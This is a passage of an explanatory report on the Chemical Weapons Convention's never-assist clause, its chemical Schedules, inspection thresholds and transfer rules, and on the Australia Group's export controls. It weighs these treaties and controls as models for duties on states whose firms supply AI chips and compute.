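# The Chemical Weapons Convention's never-assist clause and the Australia Group's precursor controls as models for AI chip suppliers

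## What are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group, and why are they compared with AI chip controls?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls on goods useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Both exist because a weapons programme can buy many of the materials for a chemical weapon from firms that make them for other purposes. Some writers on AI governance see a similar pattern in the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems. They propose that states whose firms supply those chips, or rent out access to them, should accept duties like those chemical suppliers already have.

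### The Convention

States negotiated the Convention in the Conference on Disarmament. Governments began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it took legal effect on 29 April 1997. Its parties agree never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy their weapons and the plants that made them. No state may join with reservations, which would exempt it from particular provisions. The central provision for suppliers is Article I(1)(d), the never-assist clause. Under it, each party promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the Convention prohibits its parties from doing (*Article I*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

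The Convention also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to administer it. Every party is automatically a member. According to *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, a short legal guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), parties make yearly declarations about their chemical industry, and OPCW inspectors carry out routine visits based on those declarations. The inspectors can also make a challenge inspection, solely to establish the facts when someone suspects a breach, and can investigate alleged uses of chemical weapons.

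Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) counts 193 parties as of 15 August 2025. Four members of the United Nations are not parties. Israel signed on the opening day in 1993 but has never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor acceded. The ICRC considers the ban on using chemical weapons to be customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty, but the customary rule it cites covers use, not supply.

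The Convention binds governments, but companies own most chemicals, so it requires each party to pass domestic laws. Each party must make the prohibited activities crimes, apply those criminal laws to its nationals when they act abroad, and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Chemical manufacturers therefore encounter the Convention mostly through national laws and officials.

### The Australia Group

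In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and it became clear that Iraq had bought at least some of the materials through legitimate trade, from suppliers in several Western states. Several governments responded with export controls, but the controls differed from country to country and buyers soon tried to get around them, so Australia proposed a meeting to bring them into line. Fifteen countries and the European Commission held that meeting in Brussels in June 1985. (The Australia Group's *History* credits the UN team with both discoveries, as Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, broadly does too. The Romania National Agency for Export Controls' *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005) lists the evidence about supply as a separate ground for the controls.)

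The group now has 42 countries and the European Union as participants, and it has expanded its scope from chemical weapons to include biological ones. It is still informal, and its participants have no legally binding obligations to one another. According to the Romanian agency, it depends on their commitment to its goals and the strength of their national measures. Brockmann, a researcher with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes an annual plenary that decides by consensus, a permanent Australian chair, and a small secretariat in Australia's foreign ministry. The group has no inspectors. After its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group (2026) repeated that all participants keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement and judge proliferation risks for themselves.

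Australia Group participants agree on lists of sensitive items and on guidelines for judging exports, and each government then writes these into its own law. Listed items can still be exported with a licence. The group's *Background Paper* explains that a government refuses a licence only when it has a particular concern that the goods may end up in a weapons programme. Export-control officials call this diversion, meaning that the goods pass to a user, or to a use, other than the one declared.

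A government that breaks the Convention violates international law, and other parties can ask for an inspection. The Australia Group's guidelines are only a political understanding, so if a government departs from them, the other participants can complain or trust it less with information, but they have no legal claim against it on that ground alone. The difference is much smaller for companies. An exporter in a participating country who ships a listed chemical without a licence commits an offence under that country's law, even though the group that drew up the list is informal.

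Every participant in the Australia Group is also a party to the Convention, and the participants present their licensing as a way of carrying out Article I, including the never-assist clause. But the group is older than the treaty, since its members were already meeting eight years before the Convention opened for signature and twelve years before it entered into force. That order is relevant to discussions of whether AI might get supplier coordination or a global treaty.

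### Dual-use goods and precursors

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in pen ink. PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* notes that it can also be used to make mustard agents, the blistering poisons that armies first used on a large scale in the First World War. The Convention defines a precursor as any chemical that takes part, at any stage, in the production of a toxic chemical, so thiodiglycol is a precursor. It is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and weapons uses.

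"Dual-use" is the wider of the two terms. It covers equipment as well as chemicals, including chemicals that can do harm as they are. For example, industry uses chlorine worldwide, and the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites its recent use as a weapon.

The Convention regulates such goods according to their purpose. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose the Convention allows, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A drum of thiodiglycol in an ink factory is therefore a raw material, but the same drum is legally a chemical weapon if a government keeps it for making mustard agent, even if it is never used.

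This rule classifies the drum by its intended purpose, so it is less helpful to an exporter, who cannot tell from the drum what the buyer intends. The exporter has to rely on other evidence: who the buyer is, whether the quantity makes sense for the stated business, and whether the goods are likely to be passed on to someone else. A flat ban on exports would make these checks unnecessary but would also stop the trade in ink, so governments in the Australia Group license such goods case by case.

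### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor that can carry out enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. A large AI model consists of numbers called weights. Developers need AI chips to train such a model because training uses large amounts of data to adjust the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. "Compute" is the available capacity for this arithmetic, whether it is used to train models or to run them afterwards.

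A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP per second. The two measures are easy to confuse, but they differ as litres differ from litres per minute.

A single chip is of little use for the largest AI training runs. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 1,979 teraFLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI's summary of its research findings puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100 at full rated speed would need roughly 8,000 years for that run. About 29,000 H100s could finish it in 100 days at that speed, but a developer would need a good many more in practice because chips fall well short of their rated speed during training. Epoch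 AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer runs of unpublished size may well be larger.

The same unit can measure a data centre's capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do around 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days OpenAI took to do one. With figures like these, an official can at least ask whether the chips in a proposed sale would be enough for a training run of a given size, much as a licensing officer asks whether an order of thiodiglycol is more than an ink maker would need.

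*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on how governments might use compute to regulate AI, explains why regulators are interested in chips. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Computing power is also easy to measure. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

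The user of a chip often does not own it. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, which names Microsoft and Oracle among OpenAI's main providers in 2026. "Supplier" can therefore mean either a company that sells chips and ships them to customers, or one that keeps the chips in its own data centre and sells remote access to them, in which case no goods cross a border. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks ownership and use of compute separately for much the same reason.

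### The analogy and its two halves

The basic argument is that because a few states supply an input that others could misuse, those states have duties about whom they supply and for what. A supplier duty is a legal or political obligation that a state has because it, or firms under its jurisdiction, supply something. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* is one source of the comparison between chips and chemicals.

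Each step of the argument can fail. Suppliers may not stay few. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also regards access to chips as a key lever, warns that countries could eventually build their own chip industries and so remove the opportunity for control. "Misuse" needs a definition that supplier and buyer both recognise. The last step, from supplying something to owing a duty, also needs support. When governments imposed their chemical export controls in 1984, they were responding to a violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which already prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, so they could say that their firms had helped a buyer break an existing rule. Someone who proposes a supplier duty for AI has to name the rule that the buyer would be breaking, or explain why the duty doesn't need one.

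Two separate proposals are often discussed together. One is a binding promise not to help, modeled on the never-assist clause, and the other is a practical arrangement among exporters, modeled on the Australia Group. A state could accept either without the other. The promise works best when nearly everyone makes it, including buyers, but it doesn't specify how a government should examine a particular shipment. The exporters' arrangement needs only the countries that sell the goods or through which the goods might pass, and it can start without a treaty, but it gives buyers no say in the rules.

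The binding promise never to assist raises questions about how much a government must know about a customer before a sale counts as assistance, and whether the government must also control its firms or only refrain from giving help itself. States writing such a clause for AI would also have to define the prohibited activity.

The questions about the Australia Group are more practical. They include who decides what goes on the control list, and what happens when one country refuses a sale that a competitor in another country would like to make. They also include whether such controls have ever kept a determined state from getting what it wanted, and whether a group of suppliers may restrict trade with countries that have also signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and complied with it.

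AI chips are compared with chemical precursors such as thiodiglycol because both are lawful goods with a dangerous use. But a weapons maker uses up the chemical, while the chips remain after a training run, and whoever ran it may have done so from another country. These differences leave open how much of the chemical model applies to chips.

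## What does the promise never to assist forbid?

The never-assist clause is a single, broad sentence. It forbids each party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone, by any means and in any situation, to do what the treaty bars its own parties from doing. The clause does not define assistance. It also leaves open how much a government must know about its customer before a sale counts as assistance, which matters more to a supplier than anything else in the text.

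### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Never under any circumstances" introduces all the prohibitions in Article I(1), so it applies to both use and assistance. The U.S. State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, submitted to the Senate, explains that the phrase bars a party from answering a gas attack in kind, whether or not the attacker has joined the treaty. It follows that a party may not send precursors to an ally under gas attack. It may send gas masks, because Article X expressly allows parties to transfer means of protection.

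The 1925 Geneva Protocol was weaker on this point. The Department of State reads the Protocol and its reservations as barring the United States only from using chemical weapons first. Serbin (2025) points out in *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* that no party to the Convention can keep a right of reprisal, because the treaty does not allow such reservations.

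No emergency suspends the promise while a state remains a party, but a state can withdraw. Article XVI allows this on 90 days' notice if the state decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state has to tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

A state that withdrew from the Convention would still act unlawfully if it knowingly helped another government use chemical weapons. Article XVI preserves a departing state's duties under other rules of international law, including the customary ban on using these weapons, and a general rule forbids aiding another state's wrongful act. The customary ban would not cover help with stockpiling.

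The three verbs cover different kinds of involvement. The ICRC's *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities* analyses them as they appear in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose assistance clause has the same wording. To assist is to help or support. To encourage is to persuade someone by giving support and advice, and to induce is to succeed in persuading them. The ICRC quotes the Oxford commentary on the Chemical Weapons Convention edited by Krutzsch, Myjer and Trapp, which counts money, technical know-how, specialised staff, military instructors and help in concealing a prohibited activity as assistance.

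The United States has already raised concealment as a concern under the clause. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2019) invoked the clause against Russia over the Syrian government's chemical attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, citing joint air operations, negotiations to retake the area from opposition forces, and help in covering up the attack afterwards. The department certified that Russia had broken the Convention by using a nerve agent in Britain, but on assistance to Syria it reported only "serious concerns". In November 2019, the US representative to the OPCW accused Russia of helping Syria hide its use of chemical weapons, and Moscow quickly denied it, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Russia had argued for months that the OPCW doctored its report on Douma.

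The phrase "in any way" extends the ban to help of any form. The ICRC reads it as covering omissions as well as acts, and Casey-Maslen (2018), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, reads it as covering indirect as well as direct help. The states that drafted the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions left the phrase out because some NATO members wanted to remain free to plan joint operations with the United States.

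The promise not to assist "anyone" covers every kind of recipient, including terrorist groups and the four UN members outside the treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State, a party may not help another state, a company or an individual do what the treaty prohibits, and so cannot get around its own obligations by working through someone else.

Under the last phrase, "prohibited to a State Party", the help a party may give depends on the parties' own obligations, not the recipient's. North Korea has not joined the Convention and doesn't violate it by stockpiling nerve agent, but a party that helps North Korea do so violates the Convention. A supplier therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its customer broke no treaty. The phrase also limits the ban in the supplier's favour. A party may make ink, so it may help anyone else make ink, even with a chemical that could have been used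 to make mustard agent.

### What the clause adds to the ban on transfers

Article I(1)(a) already forbids a party to "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone" (U.S. Department of State, *Article I General Obligations*). A precursor meant for weapons is legally a chemical weapon, so shipping precursors could breach this ban even without the never-assist clause. "Indirectly" would cover a sale through a middleman.

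The never-assist clause is needed to cover things a weapons programme buys that are not themselves chemical weapons. Equipment counts as a chemical weapon only if it was designed specifically for use directly with chemical munitions, and the Department of State interprets "directly" as "solely" in its analysis. An ordinary reactor vessel from a chemical plant, a bank loan and a visiting engineer all fall outside that definition. A party that provides any of these to a weapons programme has assisted it without transferring a chemical weapon.

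### Assistance clauses in other weapons treaties

The Convention's drafters based its never-assist clause on older ones, and later treaties copied it. The clauses differ mostly in who makes the promise and whom it covers.

| Treaty | Who promises | Whom they may not help | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article I | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Making, acquiring or gaining control of nuclear weapons |
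| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article III | All parties | States, groups of states and international organisations | Making or acquiring biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | All parties | Anyone | Anything the treaty prohibits to its parties |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997), Article 1 | All parties | Anyone | Anything the treaty prohibits to its parties |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause already had the verbs "assist", "encourage" and "induce" and the words "in any way", but it covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. One nuclear-weapon state can therefore help another improve its arsenal without breaching it. The Biological Weapons Convention's clause binds all parties equally, but its ban on assistance doesn't cover help to companies and individuals. A separate ban in the same article, on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever",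 partly makes up for this. A government that gave a terrorist group a culture of anthrax would breach the ban on transfers, but one that gave the group only advice would breach neither ban. The Security Council addressed that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to refrain from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The Mine Ban Treaty is the most useful comparison because its clause uses the same words as the Convention's and its parties have publicly disagreed about them. Britain told the other parties that it read "assist" broadly, and its examples of unacceptable conduct included training others to use mines, agreeing rules of engagement that permit them, and transporting them. Australia declared on joining that the word meant only "actual and direct physical participation" in a prohibited activity. Both countries, along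 with Canada, the Czech Republic and Norway, also declared that merely taking part in joint operations with forces outside the treaty is not assistance. The ICRC prefers the broad reading, since a ban on helping "in any way" can hardly cover only physical participation.

These declarations were about military alliances, which raise fewer problems for chemical weapons because so few states remain outside the Convention. For a chemical supplier, the hard cases involve trade, where the disagreement is over what the supplier must know.

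### What must the helper know?

In the ICRC's view, an act is assistance only if it contributes significantly to the prohibited activity, or would do so in the normal course of events, though the weapons programme need not depend on it. Slighter help doesn't count, whatever the helper knows. This test clearly covers supplying a precursor but not delivering office chairs to the same plant. The ICRC also treats the duty as free-standing, so a state can breach it even if its customer never makes a weapon.

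The clause does not specify what state of mind the supplier must have. On one reading, a state breaches it only if it *intends* its help to serve a prohibited act. "Encourage" and "induce", which appear alongside "assist", both describe efforts to bring something about, and it is natural to read "assist" the same way. The commentary by the UN's International Law Commission on the general rule about aiding wrongful acts refers to aid given with a view to facilitating the act. After the nuclear ban treaty was adopted, Austria similarly described assistance as measures taken with the "object and purpose of actively supporting" prohibited activities.

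The best practical argument for this reading concerns trade. The Convention's preamble favours free trade in chemicals for permitted purposes. A government that licenses many lawful shipments could not be sure of complying with one of the treaty's most basic articles if every lie by a buyer put it in violation.

But requiring knowledge is enough to protect a supplier whom the buyer has deceived, since that supplier doesn't know about the weapon. Requiring intent would also protect a government that knows the chemical is going into a weapon and sells it for the money. A treaty meant to exclude chemical weapons completely seems unlikely to protect that sale. During the negotiation of the nuclear ban treaty, Sweden proposed to insert "intentionally" before the verbs "assist", "encourage" and "induce", and other states did not accept the change.

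The second reading, that *knowledge* is enough, has the most support. The ICRC and Casey-Maslen adopt it for the nuclear ban treaty, and it matches the general rule of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for aid it gives "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". Chatham House (2016) illustrates that rule with a state that lends its airbases for another state's unlawful strikes. The argument for this reading is that a government chooses to contribute to a weapon if it gives help knowing that the help will go into one, whatever it hopes to gain.

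The evidence for this reading comes largely from a treaty negotiated a quarter of a century after the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it carries over only because the words are identical. The ICRC's test is also looser than it first appears. One sentence requires knowledge that the help *would*, in the ordinary course of events, assist a prohibited activity, but the next requires reasonable certainty only that the help was *capable* of contributing significantly. Every exporter of thiodiglycol knows that it can be made into mustard agent, so the second version alone would prohibit the whole trade. The ICRC's example suggests a better test, in which knowledge can be inferred if the goods are closely tied to the weapon and there are also "reliable indicators" that the recipient intends to make one. The supplier can then rebut the inference by showing circumstances that kept it from knowing.

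On the third reading, *carelessness* is enough to breach the clause. The clause contains no mental element, and it forbids assistance in any way, which in the ICRC's view includes omissions. Failing to check a customer is an omission. Another argument is that if only knowledge counted, governments would have a reason to stay ignorant, which they could easily do by having their licensing offices ask no questions. The way states argue in international disputes also gives this reading some support. At a University of Nottingham workshop, one participant argued that states' submissions rely more on duties of due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent harm, than on the general rule against complicity.

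This argument shows that carelessness should have legal consequences, but not that they belong under Article I(1)(d). The Convention has separate duties of prevention, including the Article VII duty to ban private persons from prohibited activities and punish those who engage in them. The ICRC makes the same distinction for the nuclear ban treaty, where conduct that falls short of assistance may still violate the duty to prevent prohibited activities. The knowledge reading is therefore the best overall, though it has a real weakness that is easiest to see in a concrete case.

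### One shipment, three governments

Suppose that a firm sells 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a trading company abroad. The trading company passes it to an army, which makes mustard agent. The exporting government approved the sale. Consider three versions of that government:

- Government A has an intelligence report that the trader buys for the army's weapons programme.
- Government B has no such report, but its licensing officer notices that the order is far larger than local ink makers could use and that the trader won't name its customer.
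- Government C approves every application without reading it.

If the clause requires intent, B and C are safe, and even A can defend itself by arguing that it wanted the export revenue and was indifferent to the mustard agent. A court might still infer intent from what A knew.

If knowledge is enough, A is in breach, even if a navy seized the cargo on the way, because the duty does not depend on whether anyone makes the weapon. B's case is harder. Its contribution is plainly significant, so the answer depends on how strong the signs of the army's intentions were. An oversized order and a secretive buyer justify suspicion but do not establish reasonable certainty. If the army's programme were public knowledge, the same facts would probably be enough, and B would have to explain what kept it from knowing. The same inference could then apply to C. Without a well-known programme, however, C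 has not breached the clause, and it is in a better position than B, even though B looked at the application and C did not.

If carelessness is enough, the result depends on whether that means recklessness or negligence. Lawyers usually call someone reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligent if a reasonable person would have noticed the risk. B was reckless. C was negligent but perhaps not reckless, since nobody in its licensing office ever thought of the risk, so only a negligence standard clearly covers all three governments.

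The ban on transfers does not remove the difficulty. The thiodiglycol is a chemical weapon unless it is "intended" for a permitted purpose, and the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. If the army's intention is enough, all three governments may have let a chemical weapon leave the country, but if the exporter's intention counts instead, the argument about knowledge applies again.

### How the duty reaches companies and individuals

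In the example, a firm shipped the chemical and the government only approved the shipment. Casey-Maslen stresses, in discussing the nuclear ban treaty, that assisting is not the same as permitting. The never-assist clause alone would therefore be a weak control on private trade, so the Convention also relies on Article VII, which requires states to pass national criminal legislation. Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered this requirement possibly the most important innovation in the treaty's compliance system.

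According to OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a party's criminal laws must bind companies as well as people on its own territory, and the party must not permit prohibited activity in any place under its control. But the requirement to apply those laws to nationals abroad covers only "natural persons", or human beings. If a company helps a weapons programme from a plant overseas, its home state must be able to prosecute any of its citizens who took part, but Article VII does not require it to prosecute the company.

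According to the U.S. Department of State, the negotiators could not agree on whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed abroad by a company it partly owns. They instead attached the treaty's duties to places under a state's jurisdiction or control, which are easier to identify. The main responsibility for an overseas plant falls on the country where it stands.

Article VII leaves each legislature to define the exact offence, so the argument about knowledge recurs in national law. The model law that the OPCW's preparatory commission circulated in 1996 repeats the never-assist clause almost word for word and specifies no mental element. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* adds one, punishing anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" assists, encourages or induces a prohibited activity with life imprisonment or a fine of $1,000,000. The US standard is narrower. Section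 229 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime "knowingly" to assist or induce another person to develop, acquire or use a chemical weapon.

If the exporter of the thiodiglycol were in Government B's position, with an oversized order and an evasive buyer, a prosecutor in Kiribati would have to prove that the exporter saw the risk and took it. An American prosecutor would have to prove knowledge, and the same evidence might not be enough. An exporter who never thought about the buyer would probably escape both offences. A lesser offence in Kiribati could still apply. Exporting any chemical on the Convention's Schedules, which include thiodiglycol, without official consent carries up to a year in prison or a fine of $100,000, and the section does not mention intention or recklessness. A licence requirement like this is a much simpler way to deal with careless exporters than a ban on assistance.

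The statutes also differ in reach. With its Attorney-General's consent, Kiribati can prosecute offences committed abroad by its citizens, its residents or anyone later present in the country. Sweden goes further, claiming jurisdiction over crimes against the Convention regardless of where they happen or who commits them. Kiribati's statute also attributes to a company the state of mind of an employee acting within the scope of the job, so a firm cannot plead that its directors knew nothing.

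Such differences can obstruct cross-border prosecutions. As the OPCW explained in 1998, states often give each other legal help only when the conduct is a crime in both countries. A reckless exporter could be a criminal in one state party and not in another, even though both have carried out Article VII in good faith.

A larger problem is that many parties have not fully carried it out. Eighteen months after the Convention entered into force, only 40 of its 119 parties had told the OPCW what laws they had passed, and the OPCW judged only 26 sets of laws comprehensive enough to work. By 31 July 2023, 128 parties had legislation covering all the basic measures, another 33 had legislation covering some of them, and 32 had none (OPCW 2024). In those 32 countries, an exporter who knowingly supplies a weapons programme may be breaking no national law written to enforce the government's promise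 never to assist anyone.

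## Which chemicals does the Convention regulate, and what may be traded?

The Convention regulates chemicals through a broad definition and three lists. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical or precursor that someone holds for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the treaty names it. The lists, called Schedules, name particular chemicals and families of chemicals, and largely determine which plants governments must declare, which the OPCW inspects, and which exports the treaty restricts. An exporter therefore deals mostly with the Schedules, although the definition covers many more chemicals.

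### The general purpose criterion

The Convention regulates chemicals by purpose, type and quantity, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

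The condition about type and quantity means that a government cannot justify its chemical holdings simply by claiming a permitted purpose. It could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not fifty tonnes.

The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a weapons programme cannot get around the ban by picking a substance that isn't on a list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also synthesise. No Schedule lists it. The OPCW's Director-General replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used for its toxic properties to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, regardless of its origin. The reply did not settle whether the governments were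 right about the poisoning. Researchers once studied epibatidine as a painkiller, and a laboratory that kept a small amount for that work would not have a chemical weapon.

The same reasoning applies to tear gas. Police may use it for riot control, but Article I forbids its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed that several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas.

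International inspectors could not visit every firm that handles toxic chemicals, so Article VI of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) divides the work between them and national governments. Each party must take the measures necessary to ensure that people under its jurisdiction make, use and transfer toxic chemicals and precursors only for permitted purposes. This duty applies whether or not a chemical is listed in the Convention's Schedules, but international verification covers only scheduled chemicals and certain types of plant. Chlorine, for example, is on no Schedule, so its control depends almost entirely on national governments.

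### What is on each Schedule

OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the lists of chemicals, called Schedules, and the criteria for adding a chemical to them. It also states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use. States have developed or used some of them as weapons, and others pose a high risk for another reason, such as a close resemblance to a listed agent. The schedule includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, the mustard agents, and the natural toxins ricin and saxitoxin. According to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, doctors lawfully use some of these chemicals against cancer, and monitoring programmes for shellfish poisoning use saxitoxin to calibrate their tests.

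Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that also pose a risk but that industry may make in large quantities. It includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies have used as weapons and manufacturers use to make plastics. It also includes triethanolamine, which is an ingredient in shampoos and household cleaners and a precursor of nitrogen mustard.

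A chemical's place on the lists therefore depends on its commercial importance as well as its danger. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, yet it is on the least restrictive list because so many lawful businesses need it.

Many entries cover whole families of related chemicals. The *Handbook on Chemicals* page from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC) describes a handbook with 2,236 scheduled chemicals that parties declared between 1997 and the end of 2023.

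### How the lists change

Parties can change the Schedules more easily than the main articles of the treaty. Under Article XV, any party may propose a technical change to the annexes. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The recommendation stands if no party objects to it within another 90 days. If a party does object, the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote, decides at its next session. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties.

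The parties changed the Schedules for the first time in 2019. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The agent was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but it was not on Schedule 1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents, and Russia made its own proposal. The Executive Council backed the three-country proposal in January 2019, but it still went to the Conference, which approved both proposals at its 24th session that November. According to OPCW (2020), the new duties on declarations and transfers took effect on 7 June 2020.

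Those duties therefore began more than two years after the attack. Until then, a government could make one of these agents for protective research without declaring the laboratory as a Schedule 1 facility, and send a sample to another country without notifying the OPCW. Using the agents as weapons was illegal throughout, and the delay affected only what governments had to report and which transfers the Schedules restricted.

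### Which plants governments declare and the OPCW inspects

The Convention's Verification Annex sets the amounts above which a government must declare a plant site and the OPCW may inspect it. The figures below are per calendar year.

| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declaration | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Any amount at a party's main approved facility or its facility for protective work; above 100 g at other facilities | Every declared facility |
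| Schedule 2, part A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Production, processing or consumption | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A: all others | Production, processing or consumption | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, total for the site | Production | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
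| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production at one plant | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

The OPCW receives no declaration about a site below the threshold. The UK government's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), gives the example of a site with three plants that are expected to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. The total of 21 tonnes is below the threshold, so the operator doesn't submit a declaration.

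The last two rows of the table cover plants that make no scheduled chemical but might be able to. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex Part IX* exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. It also limits inspections of these plants and Schedule 3 sites combined. Each year, a party receives at most three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A party reaches the limit of 20 at 340 sites. In a country with 1,000, inspectors would need at least 50 years to visit every site once.

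Inspectors also look for different things at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. At a Schedule 2 site, they have 96 hours to check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to prohibited activities, and the inspected government must provide access to records as appropriate. The Schedule 3 rules, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part VIII*, do not make diversion a specific aim. Inspectors have 24 hours to check that the plant's activities match its declaration and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, and they see records only if the inspected government agrees that this would help. The declaration gives the site's output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Such an inspection is a reasonable way to find a hidden nerve-agent line, but it would reveal little about where a phosgene maker's customers send what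 they buy.

Governments have declared thousands of plant sites. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had conducted 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 parties, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. No party had ever requested a challenge inspection. In 2025, the OPCW conducted 200 industry inspections in 39 parties: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at plants making unlisted chemicals. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March 2026 that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries could prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

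The industry that handles scheduled chemicals is concentrated in a few countries. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 parties that expected to operate Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 and 37 that expected activity at Schedule 2 or 3 sites. Of the 90 parties that eventually declared activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025, and Kuwait's declaration was a year late.

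### The transfer rules

The rules are strictest for Schedule 1. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex Part VI* allows a party to transfer these chemicals only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state, hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. The only exception is for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, which require notice only by the time of transfer.

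Governments depend on firms for this information, so a US regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports*, requires anyone planning to trade any quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical with another party to notify the government first.

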